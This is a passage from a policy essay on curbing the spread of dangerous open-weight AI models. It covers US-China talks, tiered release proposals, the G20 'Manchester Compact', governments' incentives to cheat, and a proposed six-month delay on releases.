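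Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this policy, since the state already watches Chinese internet users closely. Attacks on Chinese interests by people using such models might change it. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping praised openness but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

China may restrict its models for its own reasons. In July, officials discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced ones with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The aim was to protect national security and keep control of Chinese technology. Stopping foreign hackers was not the goal, but keeping the best weights in China would also keep them from gangs elsewhere.

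### Proposals that come close

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers would publish a model only after a rigorous assessment showed that its risks were manageable. More dangerous models could still go to vetted researchers. The system would focus on advanced models and leave the many small ones alone, which would keep most of the benefits of openness.

Its weakness is that the least careful developer decides what everyone can download. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If eight developers each independently have a 10% chance of judging the same kind of dangerous model safe by honest mistake, the chance that at least one publishes it is 57%. A shared testing institute would help if its decision bound all eight.

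The United States and China have started to talk about narrower measures. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed the system in September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Days later both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

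In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions by AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how that will work. None of these steps stops anyone from publishing weights. The exchange of testing methods may matter most for a later agreement, because the two governments can't set a common threshold until they measure danger in the same way.

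Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a broader agreement called the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists the compact's four principles: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public and stays "out of the hands of bad actors". Burnham has also offered other countries the expertise of AISI, much as Resolution 1540 invites richer states to help poorer ones.

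Only the last few words of the compact's principles concern nonproliferation, and they don't mention open weights. The G20 includes the United States and China but can't make binding law. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles. A non-binding compact could still produce the common standards that a later Council resolution would need.

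### What each side would gain, and why it might cheat

*Superintelligence Strategy* expects self-interest to lead the two powers to cooperate. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure weapons and nuclear material in Russia under the Nunn–Lugar programme, because unsecured uranium threatened both countries. An AI that could help a sect start a pandemic would likewise threaten both powers.

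Countries have less incentive to withhold AI models that help with hacking than models that help with biological weapons. Suppose that publishing a strong hacking model earns a country $10 billion in business and influence, and helps criminals do $20 billion of damage, a quarter of it at home. The country gains $5 billion by publishing, while everyone else loses $15 billion. If the model instead helped terrorists with a pathogen and the expected damage was $200 billion, again with a quarter at home, the country would lose $40 billion by publishing, so it would withhold the model even without an agreement. A deal is therefore most realistic for biology, where it is also most valuable to a restricted defender.

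A general ban on strong open models would hurt China more than the United States. American developers mostly sell access to closed models and have the chips to serve their customers, while Chinese developers rely on open models to reach users abroad. Beijing could reasonably see the ban as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Giving China access to more chips would be the obvious compensation, but Washington kept export controls out of the September talks, and the chips would also strengthen a peer rival.

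The United States has its own reasons to refuse. Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Other permanent members of the Security Council might object too, including France, which is home to Mistral, a leading developer of open-weight models.

Governments could easily cheat. A government could approve a model whose danger its own tests had understated, or let a company publish a dangerous model and then blame the company. It could also give a proxy private access to a frontier model. The duty to refuse support would forbid this, but investigators could rarely prove it. Once one country has published a dangerous model, the others gain very little by withholding an equally capable one.

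A more modest agreement would only delay open releases. If both powers made their developers wait another six months before publishing dangerous weights, an electricity company that would have finished its repairs a month too late would finish with five months to spare. A delay would be easier to accept than a permanent ban, and each side could see within days if the other had broken the agreement, because the weights would be public. But the delay would hurt some defenders, because small companies that now turn to open-weight models when closed ones refuse to help would have to wait as long as criminals do.
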